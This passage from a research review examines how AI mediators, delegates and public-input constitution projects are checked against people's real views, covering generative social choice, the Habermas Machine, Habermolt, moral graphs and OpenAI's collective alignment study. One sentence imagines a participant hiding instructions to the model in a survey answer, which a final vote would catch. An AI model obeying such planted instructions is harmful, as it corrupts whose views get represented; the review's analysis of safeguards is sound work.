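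Fish and colleagues also looked for groups that each slate had failed. They searched for the largest group whose members all rated the same statement from the other slate at a certain level and all rated their own matched statement lower. For the procedure's slate, the largest such group was five people, who felt "exceptionally" captured by a baseline statement that would ban abortion in all cases. For the baseline slate, it was nine. A violation requires 20 people. The search covered only statements these people had rated, so it can't rule out that 20 of them would have united behind a statement nobody wrote.

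Those five people hold a clear position, but the slate offers them only a softer version of it. In the original sample, about eight people favored the first-trimester cutoff most, and no statement on the slate expresses their view. The guarantee of proportional representation allows both omissions because each group has fewer than 20 people. A developer who wants a summary of public opinion can accept this, but one who wants to know what a particular member of either group thinks will get the wrong answer from the slate.

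The three near-identical statements are a drawback of the same approach. About 60 of the original participants leaned toward the pro-choice examples, so three statements out of five is the right share, but a reader learns little from the second and third. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) therefore also requires diversity. A slate fails this requirement if replacing one of its statements with one that differs from all the others would still keep balanced justified representation.

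### A final vote by the participants

For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify". After the procedure produces a slate, participants would vote on it and on statements written by other participants. The slate would be adopted only if the votes revealed no violation of the guarantee. Otherwise, the organizers could run the procedure again or choose a slate that satisfies the guarantee for the statements participants had voted on. The pilot did not include such a vote.

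Suppose 25 of 100 participants want a first-trimester cutoff, and the model overlooks them or groups them with the pro-choice majority. One of them has written a statement that all 25 rate at 5 or higher, but none would rate anything on the slate above 3. The vote reveals the omission and the slate fails, whether the cause is a poor prediction, a political bias in the model or a participant who hid instructions to the model in a survey answer. Because the vote uses real ratings, the final result is no worse than an ordinary vote on participants' own statements would produce, even if everything the model wrote was corrupt.

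The same vote would pass a slate that left out 15 people, since 15 is too few for a claim. It would also miss a group of 25 if none of them had put their shared view into a statement that all of them liked. And it would not check what the model predicted about any one person, because the condition only requires that a suitable matching exists, and the organizers can work one out from the votes. If the model had confused Ilse with Karin, the organizers would still match each of them to the right statement, and nobody would notice the mistake.

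The vote also makes participants do some of the work that the model was supposed to save them. If each of 100 participants contributes one statement, each must rate about 100 statements in addition to the slate. That may be reasonable for a national policy, but it is hardly reasonable for a verdict on each of a million conversations.

### What changed in 2025 and after

The first version of the method required a fixed number of statements and a long survey. Boehmer and colleagues replaced the fixed number with a word limit, so a group's share of the slate is measured in words. A large group can have one long statement or several short ones. Their system, PROSE, needs only some text from each person, such as a product review or a comment on a city's plans. The model's task also changes slightly. It has to find the statement of a given length that the most people would rate at or above a given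 level. The procedure starts at the highest level and gradually lowers it.

The researchers tested PROSE on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, about improving the city. They could not feasibly ask these people to rate the slates, so they used a different GPT-4o prompt from the one inside PROSE to score each person's statement from 1 to 6, and treated these scores as the truth. They also took 100 statements that PROSE had generated along the way and counted how many would reveal a violation of the guarantee.

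| Texts | Average score, PROSE | Average score, one prompt | Violations, PROSE | Violations, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings | 3.42 | 2.76 | 19% | 65% |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 14% | 36% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 10% | 39% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

PROSE's advantage over a single prompt is larger than in the abortion study. The comparison was also stricter in one respect, because PROSE had to use its own matches between people and statements, while the single prompt was given the matches that produced its highest scores. This is closer to a test of whether the model can identify each person's views. But another prompt to the same model, rather than a person, now judges whether a statement fits.

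Readers should be cautious about these scores because, for the obesity drug, a prompt with no reviews produced a slate that averaged 3.15, better than the 2.75 for the prompt with all 80. Either GPT-4o's training already covered roughly what patients say about such drugs, or the scores don't depend much on what these patients wrote.

Boehmer and colleagues compared both prompts with real behavior on Polis, the platform that hosted the Bowling Green discussion, where users vote on one another's comments. They found 51 users who had upvoted at least five of other people's comments and downvoted at least five, and took five of each per user. For 84% of these users, the average predicted score was higher for the upvoted comments than for the downvoted ones. This test is fairly lenient, because the predictions can be wrong for several of a user's ten votes and still put the averages in the right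 order.

The two prompts scored the same, and the researchers argue that they are relatively independent, since the gap between a user's upvoted and downvoted comments under one prompt had a correlation of only 0.13 with the gap under the other. But each prompt was wrong about 8 of the 51 users, and both were wrong about the same four, when independent mistakes would have overlapped on about one. These numbers are small, but we would expect two prompts to the same model to share mistakes, and a judge will not catch the mistakes it shares with the system.

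The word limit did not eliminate repetition. One of the birth control slates has 14 statements, including "This pill works well after initial side effects settle down" and another that differs only in its last words. A third statement is the single word "Disappointing."

Later work has mostly built on the method rather than repeated the pilot. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) criticizes the method for relying on general prompt instructions, which are hard to verify, and proposes applying a fairness rule each time the model chooses the next piece of text. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026), Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues want a chatbot to consult simulated members of the public before it answers a contentious question. The earlier procedures need too many model calls for this, so theirs selects a few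 simulated people, perhaps 10 out of 1,000, whose answers represent the rest.

Generative social choice's guarantee also doesn't cover small groups. When four answers are selected, a group must make up at least 25% of the population to be guaranteed one of them. In one example, about 80% of the simulated people agreed that pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors, so the dissenters were too few to be guaranteed an answer.

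Kraiczy and colleagues had no human ratings, so they measured only how well the selected simulations represented the other simulations. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) also used simulated lawmakers to compare model-written statements with political parties' press releases. Newer models may well predict ratings better than GPT-4o did in 2024, but when simulated people are also the judges, any errors in the simulation are treated as correct. A slate can then score perfectly by representing opinions that the real people don't hold.

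## Do people accept what AI mediators and AI delegates say for them?

The people whose opinions went into the abortion slate never rated it. In other studies, people rate what a model wrote from their own words. Some of these models are delegates for individuals, and others are mediators that write one statement for a whole group.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments on the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, with 5,734 people in the UK.

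### How the Habermas Machine chooses a statement

Groups of up to five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They did not talk to each other. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately wrote an opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafted 16 group statements based on the opinions.
3. A smaller model predicted how each participant would rank the 16 drafts.
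4. A voting rule picked a winner from the predicted rankings. The system repeated this process to produce several finalists.
5. Participants rated and ranked the finalists, and the same voting rule picked a winner from these real rankings.
6. Participants wrote critiques of the winner. The system used them to produce revised statements, which participants also rated and ranked.
7. Participants chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

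The system therefore uses predictions to choose which drafts people see, and the researchers use people's ratings to judge the result. Many of the same researchers later reported in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that this simulated election was the part of the system most responsible for high endorsement.

A result can be good even if some predictions are wrong. Suppose Ilse, Jonas, Karin, Luis and Mona discuss whether an assistant should help sellers write about defects in their products. Under draft A, the assistant should refuse. Under draft B, it should help only if the message states the defect. Draft C leaves the matter to the seller.

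| | Real ranking | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Jonas | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Karin | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| Luis | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Mona | B, A, C | B, A, C |

The voting rule, the Schulze method, picks the statement that beats each of the others head to head, if there is one. With the real rankings, B beats A by 3 to 2 and C by 4 to 1. With the predicted rankings, B beats A by 4 to 1 and C by 3 to 2. B wins either way. Jonas may well give it a decent rating because it is his second choice, and no one could tell from that rating that the model had his ranking backwards.

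### What the participants endorsed

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement of theirs that the group liked best. Participants saw one statement from each source and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements, even after the researchers adjusted for length (the machine's averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105).

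The human mediators were amateurs, and some of the machine's advantage may come from clearer writing. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The evidence that critiques improved the statements is stronger. In three sets of groups with 1,692 participants in total, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 64 to 68% of the time. To test whether people preferred the revised statements only because they had put more work into them, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rate statements from two versions of the machine, one of which had not received the critiques. People ranked the statements that used their critiques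 higher, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

The rating question, "do you personally agree with this statement?", is close to the endorsement test, but it concerns a statement written for the group. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse such a statement because they consider it the outcome of a fair process, even if it doesn't fully match their own view. Ilse could accept draft B for that reason while still preferring A. Her agreement would be good evidence that B is an acceptable compromise but would do little to show that B is what she thinks.

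A survey after each question came closer to asking about the individual. Participants chose the final group statement as the best expression of their current perspective 66.6% of the time, and their own original opinion 33.3% of the time. They also reported no change of view 60.3% of the time. So at least 26.9% of the time (66.6 + 60.3 − 100), people said their view had not changed and still preferred the machine's text to their own. It may have expressed their view better than a paragraph they wrote in five minutes, or their view may have shifted without their noticing.

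### How far positions moved

Participants also rated their position on each question before and after the discussions. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the share of a group on one side and the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

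Reading other people's opinions doesn't explain the convergence, because agreement did not change when 372 people rated each other's opinions without seeing a group statement. An AI mediator may not be necessary, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the winning statement came from a human mediator.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

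Groups moved toward the initial majority more often than toward the minority, but the statements gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. The minority made up 29% of participants on average, and a text analysis estimated the weight of its opinions at 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers found no sign that groups shifted more toward the majority when more of the statements leaned that way.

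These shifts complicate comparing the two tests. If someone opposes easier asylum and an hour later endorses a statement in favor of it, both answers are honest, but a model that predicted the first would be wrong about the second. The later answer can't serve as a rating independent of the process, whether or not the change of mind counts against that process.

### Criticism and the 2026 assessment

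In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues treat prediction errors as a fairness problem. If the model's predictions are wrong for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, the simulated election counts the wrong votes for them. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. Jonas would probably notice immediately that his ranking was reversed. But he should give his own ranking before seeing the prediction, because Schroeder and colleagues' annotators moved far toward the tags a model had suggested.

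The researchers also warn that maximizing endorsement in very large groups could produce short, bland statements. One remedy is to work in stages. A thousand people could form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage. It is still unknown whether people would write sincerely if a real policy depended on the result, or whether some would learn to exaggerate their views to influence the machine.

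The *Communications of the ACM* commentary *Computation and Deliberation* calls the 2024 findings statistically sound but argues that AI should enhance the human and relational side of democratic participation. The Habermas Machine leaves most of that side out, since its participants write alone and never meet. Tessler and colleagues concede that this gives people little chance to build trust or empathy, and that people may need both to keep accepting a result. The ratings don't show whether acceptance lasts, because participants gave them within minutes of reading the statements.

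### When a model writes one person's critique

Jarrett and colleagues used data from the Habermas Machine to train delegates for one step of the process. A delegate received a participant's opinion, the draft group statement, and what the participant had written about other questions. It then wrote the participant's critique of the draft. The researchers consider three standards for a good delegate:

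- **Same words:** In every situation, the delegate is as likely as the person to write any given text.
- **Same next step:** The delegate's text has the same effect on the next stage of the process, however one values that stage.
- **Same outcome:** The process ends, on average, with a result that is worth as much to the participants.

A delegate that meets one standard also meets those below it. Jarrett and colleagues prefer the third. They call the first "too strong" because much of a person's wording makes no difference to the result. If Ilse would write "doesnt say buyers get told" and her delegate writes "The statement should require sellers to inform buyers", the mediator may make the same change in response to either. The second standard becomes as strict as the first if it has to hold for every conceivable mediator and every way of valuing the next stage.

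They also call imitation "too weak". This objection applies only to imperfect copies, since a perfect copy of Ilse would lead to the same outcome as Ilse. A critique can closely resemble hers but lack the one sentence that would have changed the statement, and such errors can build up over several rounds.

If *g*ᵢ(ω) is what outcome ω is worth to person *i*, the third standard asks for a small value of

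|E[*g*ᵢ(ω) when *i* takes part] − E[*g*ᵢ(ω) when the delegate takes part]|,

where E stands for the average over many runs. The full definition takes the worst case over a range of mediators and ways to value outcomes. The experiment used one mediator and one payoff model, which estimated how much each participant would agree with the final statement.

The researchers trained delegates on critiques by 1,828 people and tested them on 462 others. Replacing people's critiques with those of trained delegates lowered the estimated payoff little or not at all, even when delegates replaced the whole group. Using untrained models instead lowered it significantly. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model's critique included this worry, while the smaller one's contained only agreement with the draft and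 praise for its nuance.

However, a delegate can match the outcome without representing the person accurately. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ sharply from the rest. When they replaced only one participant, an AI judge rated the statement produced with the weakest delegate almost as close to the original as the one produced with the best. If the mediator would have ignored Ilse's objection anyway, a delegate that writes the opposite may not harm the outcome, even though she would reject what it wrote for her.

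Nobody in this study read the critique that a model had written for them. The study used the payoff model as a substitute for their approval, and that model came from the same line of research as the mediator, so the two may share blind spots. The researchers concede that human endorsement is the most solid basis for judging fidelity. Their own results lack it, and they recommend that future studies ask people.

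A delegate that takes part in a whole discussion has a harder task, because its views also have to change when the person's would. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this against a 2017 poll in South Korea, in which a panel of citizens deliberated about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Agents built from respondents' survey records reproduced neither the panel's initial views nor how those views changed. Among agents that took a side, the initial share in favor of resuming ranged from 28.7% to 89.0% across the simulations, compared with 57.0% for the real panel. Having the agents debate did not consistently bring them closer to the panel than having each one reason alone.

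### Delegates that act while their users are away

On Habermolt, Low and colleagues' platform, a delegate interviews its user and stores what it learns in a profile. It joins discussions at regular intervals and relies on the profile when it does. Users can also send their delegate to a particular discussion, and it interviews them on the topic first.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, using a score that is higher for texts with more similar meanings. Opinions that delegates wrote without a topic interview had an average similarity of 0.745, while those based on one scored 0.649. Opinions from delegates that users ran on their own systems, probably with a wider range of models, scored 0.747. Opinions from delegates with longer profiles were no more varied and, if anything, slightly more alike.

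This suggests that the delegates fall back on what a language model would say about the topic anyway, but similar opinions would be accurate if the users really agreed. Also, only 33 opinions were based on topic interviews, compared with 766 written without one, and people who ask for an interview may already have more distinctive views.

The platform's measure of whether a group statement represents people also relies on models. For each delegate, an AI judge read the user's profile and the delegate's opinion, then chose between the group statement and a baseline statement written from a single prompt. The platform's statements won 62% of the clear decisions by one judge and 93% by the other. Statements from a prompt that asked for more specificity won 26% with the first judge and 87% with the second, so they looked much worse or much better than the baseline depending on the judge. Both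 judges also treated the profile and opinion that the delegate had written as correct.

A few users told their delegates what was wrong, in 15 critiques that led to nine saved revisions. The revisions often toned down claims, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. The overstatement may be partly due to the platform's instructions, which forbid delegates to hedge or present both sides. One user complained that the text was incomprehensible. Another gave up when the delegate accepted an objection about Soviet central planning but kept the conclusion that the objection was meant to undermine.

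### Why silence is weak evidence of acceptance

The 8 Habermolt users out of 91 who ever revised an opinion are 8.8% of the total. How many of the 91 did their delegates misrepresent? That depends on how many users read the opinions, and how many of those who found a mistake bothered to correct it. Suppose, for simplicity, that only misrepresented users make revisions. Then

share who revise = share misrepresented × share who read × share of misrepresented readers who correct.

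The same 8.8% fits very different situations:

| Users who read the opinion | Misrepresented readers who correct it | Implied share misrepresented | Misrepresented among the silent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 29% |
| 20% | 50% | 88% | 87% |

Silence is good evidence of acceptance in the first row, but most silent users in the last row have been misrepresented. The percentages for reading and correcting are invented. Still, Habermolt is unlikely to resemble the first row, because its weekly email highlights only one of the user's delegate's recent actions.

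A revision is also ambiguous, because the platform doesn't record whether the delegate made a mistake or the user changed their mind, perhaps after reading the group's statement. Correcting the profile affects only future opinions, so a user whose delegate made the same mistake in 20 discussions has to find and fix each one. Correcting a delegate takes more work the more it does for its user, so the user's silence is weaker evidence that they agree.

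The organizers would learn more by asking a random sample of the silent users than by waiting for complaints. If 50 of these users read what their delegates wrote and 15 say it does not represent them, the organizers have an estimate of 30% instead of a range from 1% to 87%.

### What people say about their own delegates

When Anthis and colleagues asked participants about their delegates, they generally agreed that the delegate had represented their opinions accurately and had not said things they wouldn't say. This is better evidence than silence, although it concerns the delegate's overall performance rather than a specific verdict.

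Even an accurate delegate can be ineffective. One participant felt that their agent "was steamrolled", and people whose delegates argued more assertively liked the process better relative to joining in person. In 5,947 discussions between delegates of simulated people, delegates instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence on the final budget. Delegates based on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those based on four other models. Two people with the same views and equally faithful delegates could therefore have different effects on the outcome, and asking them whether their delegates were accurate would not reveal the difference.

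*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) compared people's opinions of their delegates with their own independent answers. Twelve people in the UK helped build delegates to speak for them about home energy. In an interview, each participant answered three questions, saw their delegate's answers to the same questions, and helped correct the delegate's description of them where the answers differed. Later, participants and delegates separately answered questions about new situations.

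Ten of the twelve strongly agreed that their delegate represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. But the new answers matched much less consistently. Some delegates took the same side as their person every time, while at least one took the opposite side almost every time. Delegates never answered "neither", though people sometimes did. In every pair that took opposite sides on a proposal to slow down electric car charging when renewable power is scarce, the delegate was in favor and the person against.

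When participants rated their delegates, they had not seen these mismatches, only the interview answers, which they had helped to correct. Fell suggests that this process builds too much trust, and that people may also read fairly general statements as personal. The delegates matched best on questions where most people agreed, which also require the least information about the individual.

Twelve participants are too few to show how common the problem is. The topics were also unfamiliar, so some participants may not have had a settled view for the delegate to match.

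Some participants moved toward their delegate's answer during the interview. One opposed automatic control of household appliances, then realized from the delegate's answer that their real objection was to control by outside companies. Another wanted cheaper energy for poor households to depend on the time of day, partly so that people wouldn't sit and watch television all day. The delegate pointed out that such households can find it hard to change when they use energy. The participant replied that the delegate had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want", though its answer was quite different from the participant's own.

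## How have projects that write rules for AI checked them with the public?

AI developers use the word "constitution" for a written list of principles that they train a model to follow with everyone, whereas an AI delegate speaks for one person at a time. Several projects have asked members of the public to write, choose or correct such principles, which a model then applies to conversations those people never see. Some projects asked only for votes on one-sentence rules, while others had people rank complete responses.

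### Votes on one-sentence rules

In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,002 participants used Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not teach, such as an instruction to report illegal activity.

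To choose among these, they used a measure called group-aware consensus. An algorithm sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was the product of its support in the two groups:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A is twice as large as group B. A rule that 87% of each group supports scores 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76. A rule with support from 95% of group A and 70% of group B has the same overall support but scores only 0.67. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the evenly supported rule would be included. The researchers chose that cutoff only so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as the one Anthropic had already published.

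This method protects a minority from rules it dislikes, but it also favors rules that hardly anyone objects to, which are often the least useful for settling a dispute. Participants agreed about most statements anyway. On the median statement, the "agree" and "disagree" shares were 75 percentage points apart.

Constitutional AI is a two-stage method for training a model to follow a list of principles. First, the model writes responses, criticizes and revises them in light of a principle, and learns from the revisions. It then writes pairs of responses, a model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and further training makes responses like the chosen ones more likely. Huang and colleagues reworded the public's statements to suit this method, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on the public's principles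 and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

To judge the two models, the researchers recruited a different group of people from those who had voted on the rules. These raters came from a separate platform, Surge AI, and they chatted with two models at a time and chose the better response. They found little difference between the models in helpfulness or harmlessness. On standard tests, the models did equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories.

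Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of this measures whether the model follows the public's rules. Their closest test was to paste some of the principles into a conversation. The public's model tended to agree with principles that appeared only in the public constitution, while the other model tended to disagree or decline to take a position. But a model can agree with a rule when someone quotes it and still break it in other conversations. A later paper on designing constitutions, *C3AI* (2025), noted that nobody had investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

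One result shows how hard it is to predict a model's behavior from its rules. The researchers compared each model's answers to opinion polls with the answers of Americans across the political spectrum. The model trained on the public's rules matched every political group two to three percentage points less closely than the other model did. The researchers think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants may have wanted that, since wanting a neutral assistant is different from wanting one that shares your politics, but nobody asked them whether they did.

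Anthropic's experiment also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes two checks that would help here. One is to ask people about the same principle in two wordings, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", and see whether they answer consistently. The other is to force a trade-off in a concrete case and see whether people's support for a principle predicts their choice.

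*Apertus* partly checked its eleven articles with the public through a survey. Approval was high. For the article on AI identity and limits, 66.1% of respondents said that chatbots should always or definitely follow it, and another 22.4% said usually or probably. Respondents also ranked the articles by importance, and most put knowledge and reasoning well ahead of the rest. A ranking gives a model some guidance when two articles conflict, though a person who ranks honesty above autonomy in general may still make exceptions.

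Researchers still use the 2023 public constitution. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compared models by how well their responses fit its 75 clauses, as judged by GPT-5.2. But Anthropic's 79-page constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes no reference to the public experiment, as Abiri (2026) points out in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. Abiri argues that publishing a document makes a company's intentions transparent but doesn't give the public any authority over them.

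### Values that people edited and stories that they judged

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) criticizes voting on short statements because the winners are often vague. One of the public's principles, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", would not help anyone decide about the bicycle lights.

They asked 500 Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and political affiliation, for something more specific:

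1. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do.
2. GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider, then wrote a "values card" listing what the person pays attention to in such a choice. Participants could edit the card until it satisfied them.
3. Participants read three stories by GPT-4 in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser.
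4. They saw where their own value had ended up, between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether this position was fair.

If most participants agreed that moving from one value to another made someone wiser, the move became an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

A card gives more guidance than a slogan. One of the paper's examples, "Honest Exchange", begins with noticing how one's words could be misinterpreted. A model could argue that the seller's message satisfies "be honest", because it contains no false statement. It would be much harder to argue that it satisfies this card, because the message works only if buyers misinterpret it.

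The card comes closest to the endorsement test of any step in these projects, because it attributes a view to one person, who explicitly accepts or changes it. But if people can edit a card until they like it, their final approval is nearly guaranteed. In the study, 97% of participants arrived at a card and 89.1% felt well represented. The share who accepted the first draft without changes would better measure how accurately GPT-4 had captured their views. Editing itself may also build trust, as it seemed to in Fell's energy study.

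The project's best-known figure is that 89% of participants thought their value's final position was fair. They were judging the graph, and people can find it fair while still preferring their own value, as with the Habermas Machine's group statements. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a strength, because a shared set of values needs the acceptance of people whose own values did not come out on top. But the figure doesn't show that these people would accept what a model does with the winning values.

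The stories are a more serious problem. GPT-4 was instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom by working out what the two values had in common and what the new one clarified. Participants therefore judged each pair of values together with an argument for one of them. Klingefjord and colleagues warn that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people, and suggest replacing the invented stories with real ones from users' conversations. Experiments on persuasion give reason to take this warning seriously. The finished graph contained only one small cycle, meaning a chain of values in which each is judged wiser than the one before it and the first is judged wiser than the last. That would be reassuring only if participants had often seen stories in both directions for the same pair of values, because if they mostly saw one direction,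 few cycles could form however persuasive the stories were.

Participants also saw cards from the request they had chosen and from the other two, and selected those they thought would be wise to apply to their own request. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own request and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the values generalize to new situations. It could also mean that people approve of an appealing value without thinking hard about whether it fits the case. Either explanation would lead to similar percentages, so this result can't show which is right.

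The researchers also ran two Polis votes with equivalent samples, and the moral graph scored higher on every relevant question about legitimacy. Part of the reason may be that a chatbot had spent several minutes asking each moral graph participant what mattered to them. The questions were about the values and the process. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, and they say a full test of legitimacy would have to include what people think of such a model's behavior.

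### One principle at a time, or the whole constitution

In *Beyond Preferences*, researchers at Duke University compared two constitutions of ten principles each, both written by a language model. For the first, the model inferred principles that would explain which of two responses people had preferred. For the second, called the grounded constitution here, it used people's written reasons for such choices and the general statements of principle in PRISM.

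The researchers showed both constitutions to 51 people and asked which they preferred. Another 50 people each rated six principles, three from each constitution, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Grounded constitution | Inferred constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Whole constitution, preferred for oneself | 41 people | 10 people |
| Whole constitution, preferred for the US population | 40 people | 10 people |
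| Single principles, average agreement for oneself | 4.44 | 4.57 |
| Single principles, average agreement for the US population | 4.39 | 4.44 |

Four out of five people preferred the grounded constitution, but the other constitution's principles scored slightly higher on average on all nine questions about single principles. Most of these differences were too small to be statistically significant.

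This is probably because of what each list leaves out. The inferred constitution consists almost entirely of advice on style, such as "Use clear structure with paragraphs and elaboration". Few people object to such advice, so each principle gets a high rating. Readers have to see all ten principles to notice that none mentions false or harmful information. Accuracy was the reason people gave most often for preferring one constitution to the other, but the principle about accuracy came tenth when people rated all 20 separately.

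The way the researchers asked also affects the results. A choice between two constitutions counts a slight preference as a full vote, while averages on a five-point scale leave little room for differences when nearly everything scores above 4. A developer could truthfully report that people strongly agree with every principle in a constitution even if most of them would choose a different one. A popular constitution may also contain one principle that many people dislike, which a vote on the whole document would not reveal.

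The claim that "the public endorses our principles" is ambiguous unless the developer says whether people judged the principles one at a time or as a complete list. Neither kind of approval shows which verdicts people would accept.

Training creates a further mismatch because it applies the principles separately, whereas people had preferred the grounded constitution as a whole. When the researchers trained a small model on it, GPT-4.1 mini compared pairs of responses using one randomly chosen principle at a time, so the comparisons didn't directly reflect any balance between the principles that people had approved of.

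The vote on whole constitutions was consistent with the models' behavior. The researchers gave 100 provocative prompts to a model trained on each constitution. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the responses from the model with the grounded constitution and 37% from the other, a difference that did not show up in the ratings of single principles. But the researchers judged the responses themselves. They did not show them to survey participants because many of the prompts were highly toxic, so the public's opinion of the behavior is unknown. They describe their constitutions as candidates that the people affected should still discuss and ratify.

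### Rankings of complete responses

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

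This is a prediction test of the Spec and the model together. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. The model might have agreed with people nearly as often if it had just picked the responses that people tend to like. Having it rank the same responses with no Spec, or with different rules, would show how much the Spec contributes.

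OpenAI then used two methods to look for changes that would bring the Spec closer to participants' views. In the automated method, a reasoning model analyzed the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept those that made the Spec-based rankings match people's rankings more often. In the other, a researcher read the responses and people's explanations and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the explanations supported each change. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want an assistant to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent.

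After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It never asked the participants whether they approved of the final proposals, and lists this among the study's limitations. Asking is still necessary even when a new rule predicts people's rankings better. For example, if people consistently rank a sexually explicit response last because it is crude, a rule against all sexual content would match their rankings better, but many of them might reject the rule if they read it.

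Participants in this study also rated criteria for a good response to each prompt. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested how well those criteria predict people's choices in *CoVal*. Each person rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add more. The criteria are much more specific than the principles in a constitution. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion is that the response should not imply that less well-off people are lazy.

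After cleaning, 986 prompts remained with about 15 criteria each. A response earns points for every criterion it satisfies, in proportion to

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4).

A criterion that 16 people rated 6 on average is therefore worth 12 points, while one that a single person wrote and rated 6 is worth 6. The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, because criteria in the full lists often conflict. For example, for a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out religious commentary and another asks for relevant Islamic context.

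To test the scores, 982 people (685 from the original study and 297 new participants) ranked responses to 140 of the prompts. They compared three responses: the original favorite, a version rewritten to satisfy more of the criteria, and a version rewritten to be more helpful in general.

### Why the crowd was easier to predict than its members

When a person preferred one of two responses, they chose the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's ordering, which the researchers computed by averaging everyone's rankings. The scores matched that ordering for 75% of pairs with the full list of criteria and 76% with the short one. Guessing would give 50% on both measures.

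Disagreement between people can explain the gap. Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer response A to response B, and the criteria also favor A. The criteria match the crowd's ordering but are wrong about 30 people. No method that gives everyone the same prediction can do better than 70% here.

A rough calculation shows how much disagreement it would take. Let *c* be the share of pairs on which the criteria match the crowd, and *m* the average share of people who side with the majority. Then

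accuracy for individuals = *cm* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*).

If *c* is 0.75 and the accuracy for individuals is 0.61, then *m*, the typical majority, is 0.72. Two randomly chosen people would then agree on about 0.72² + 0.28² = 60% of pairs. This is only an estimate, because Hitzig and colleagues plot the measured agreement between raters on a chart but don't give the number in the text. The estimate assumes that the criteria do equally well on close and lopsided pairs. They probably do better on lopsided ones, in which case the typical majority is smaller than 72%.

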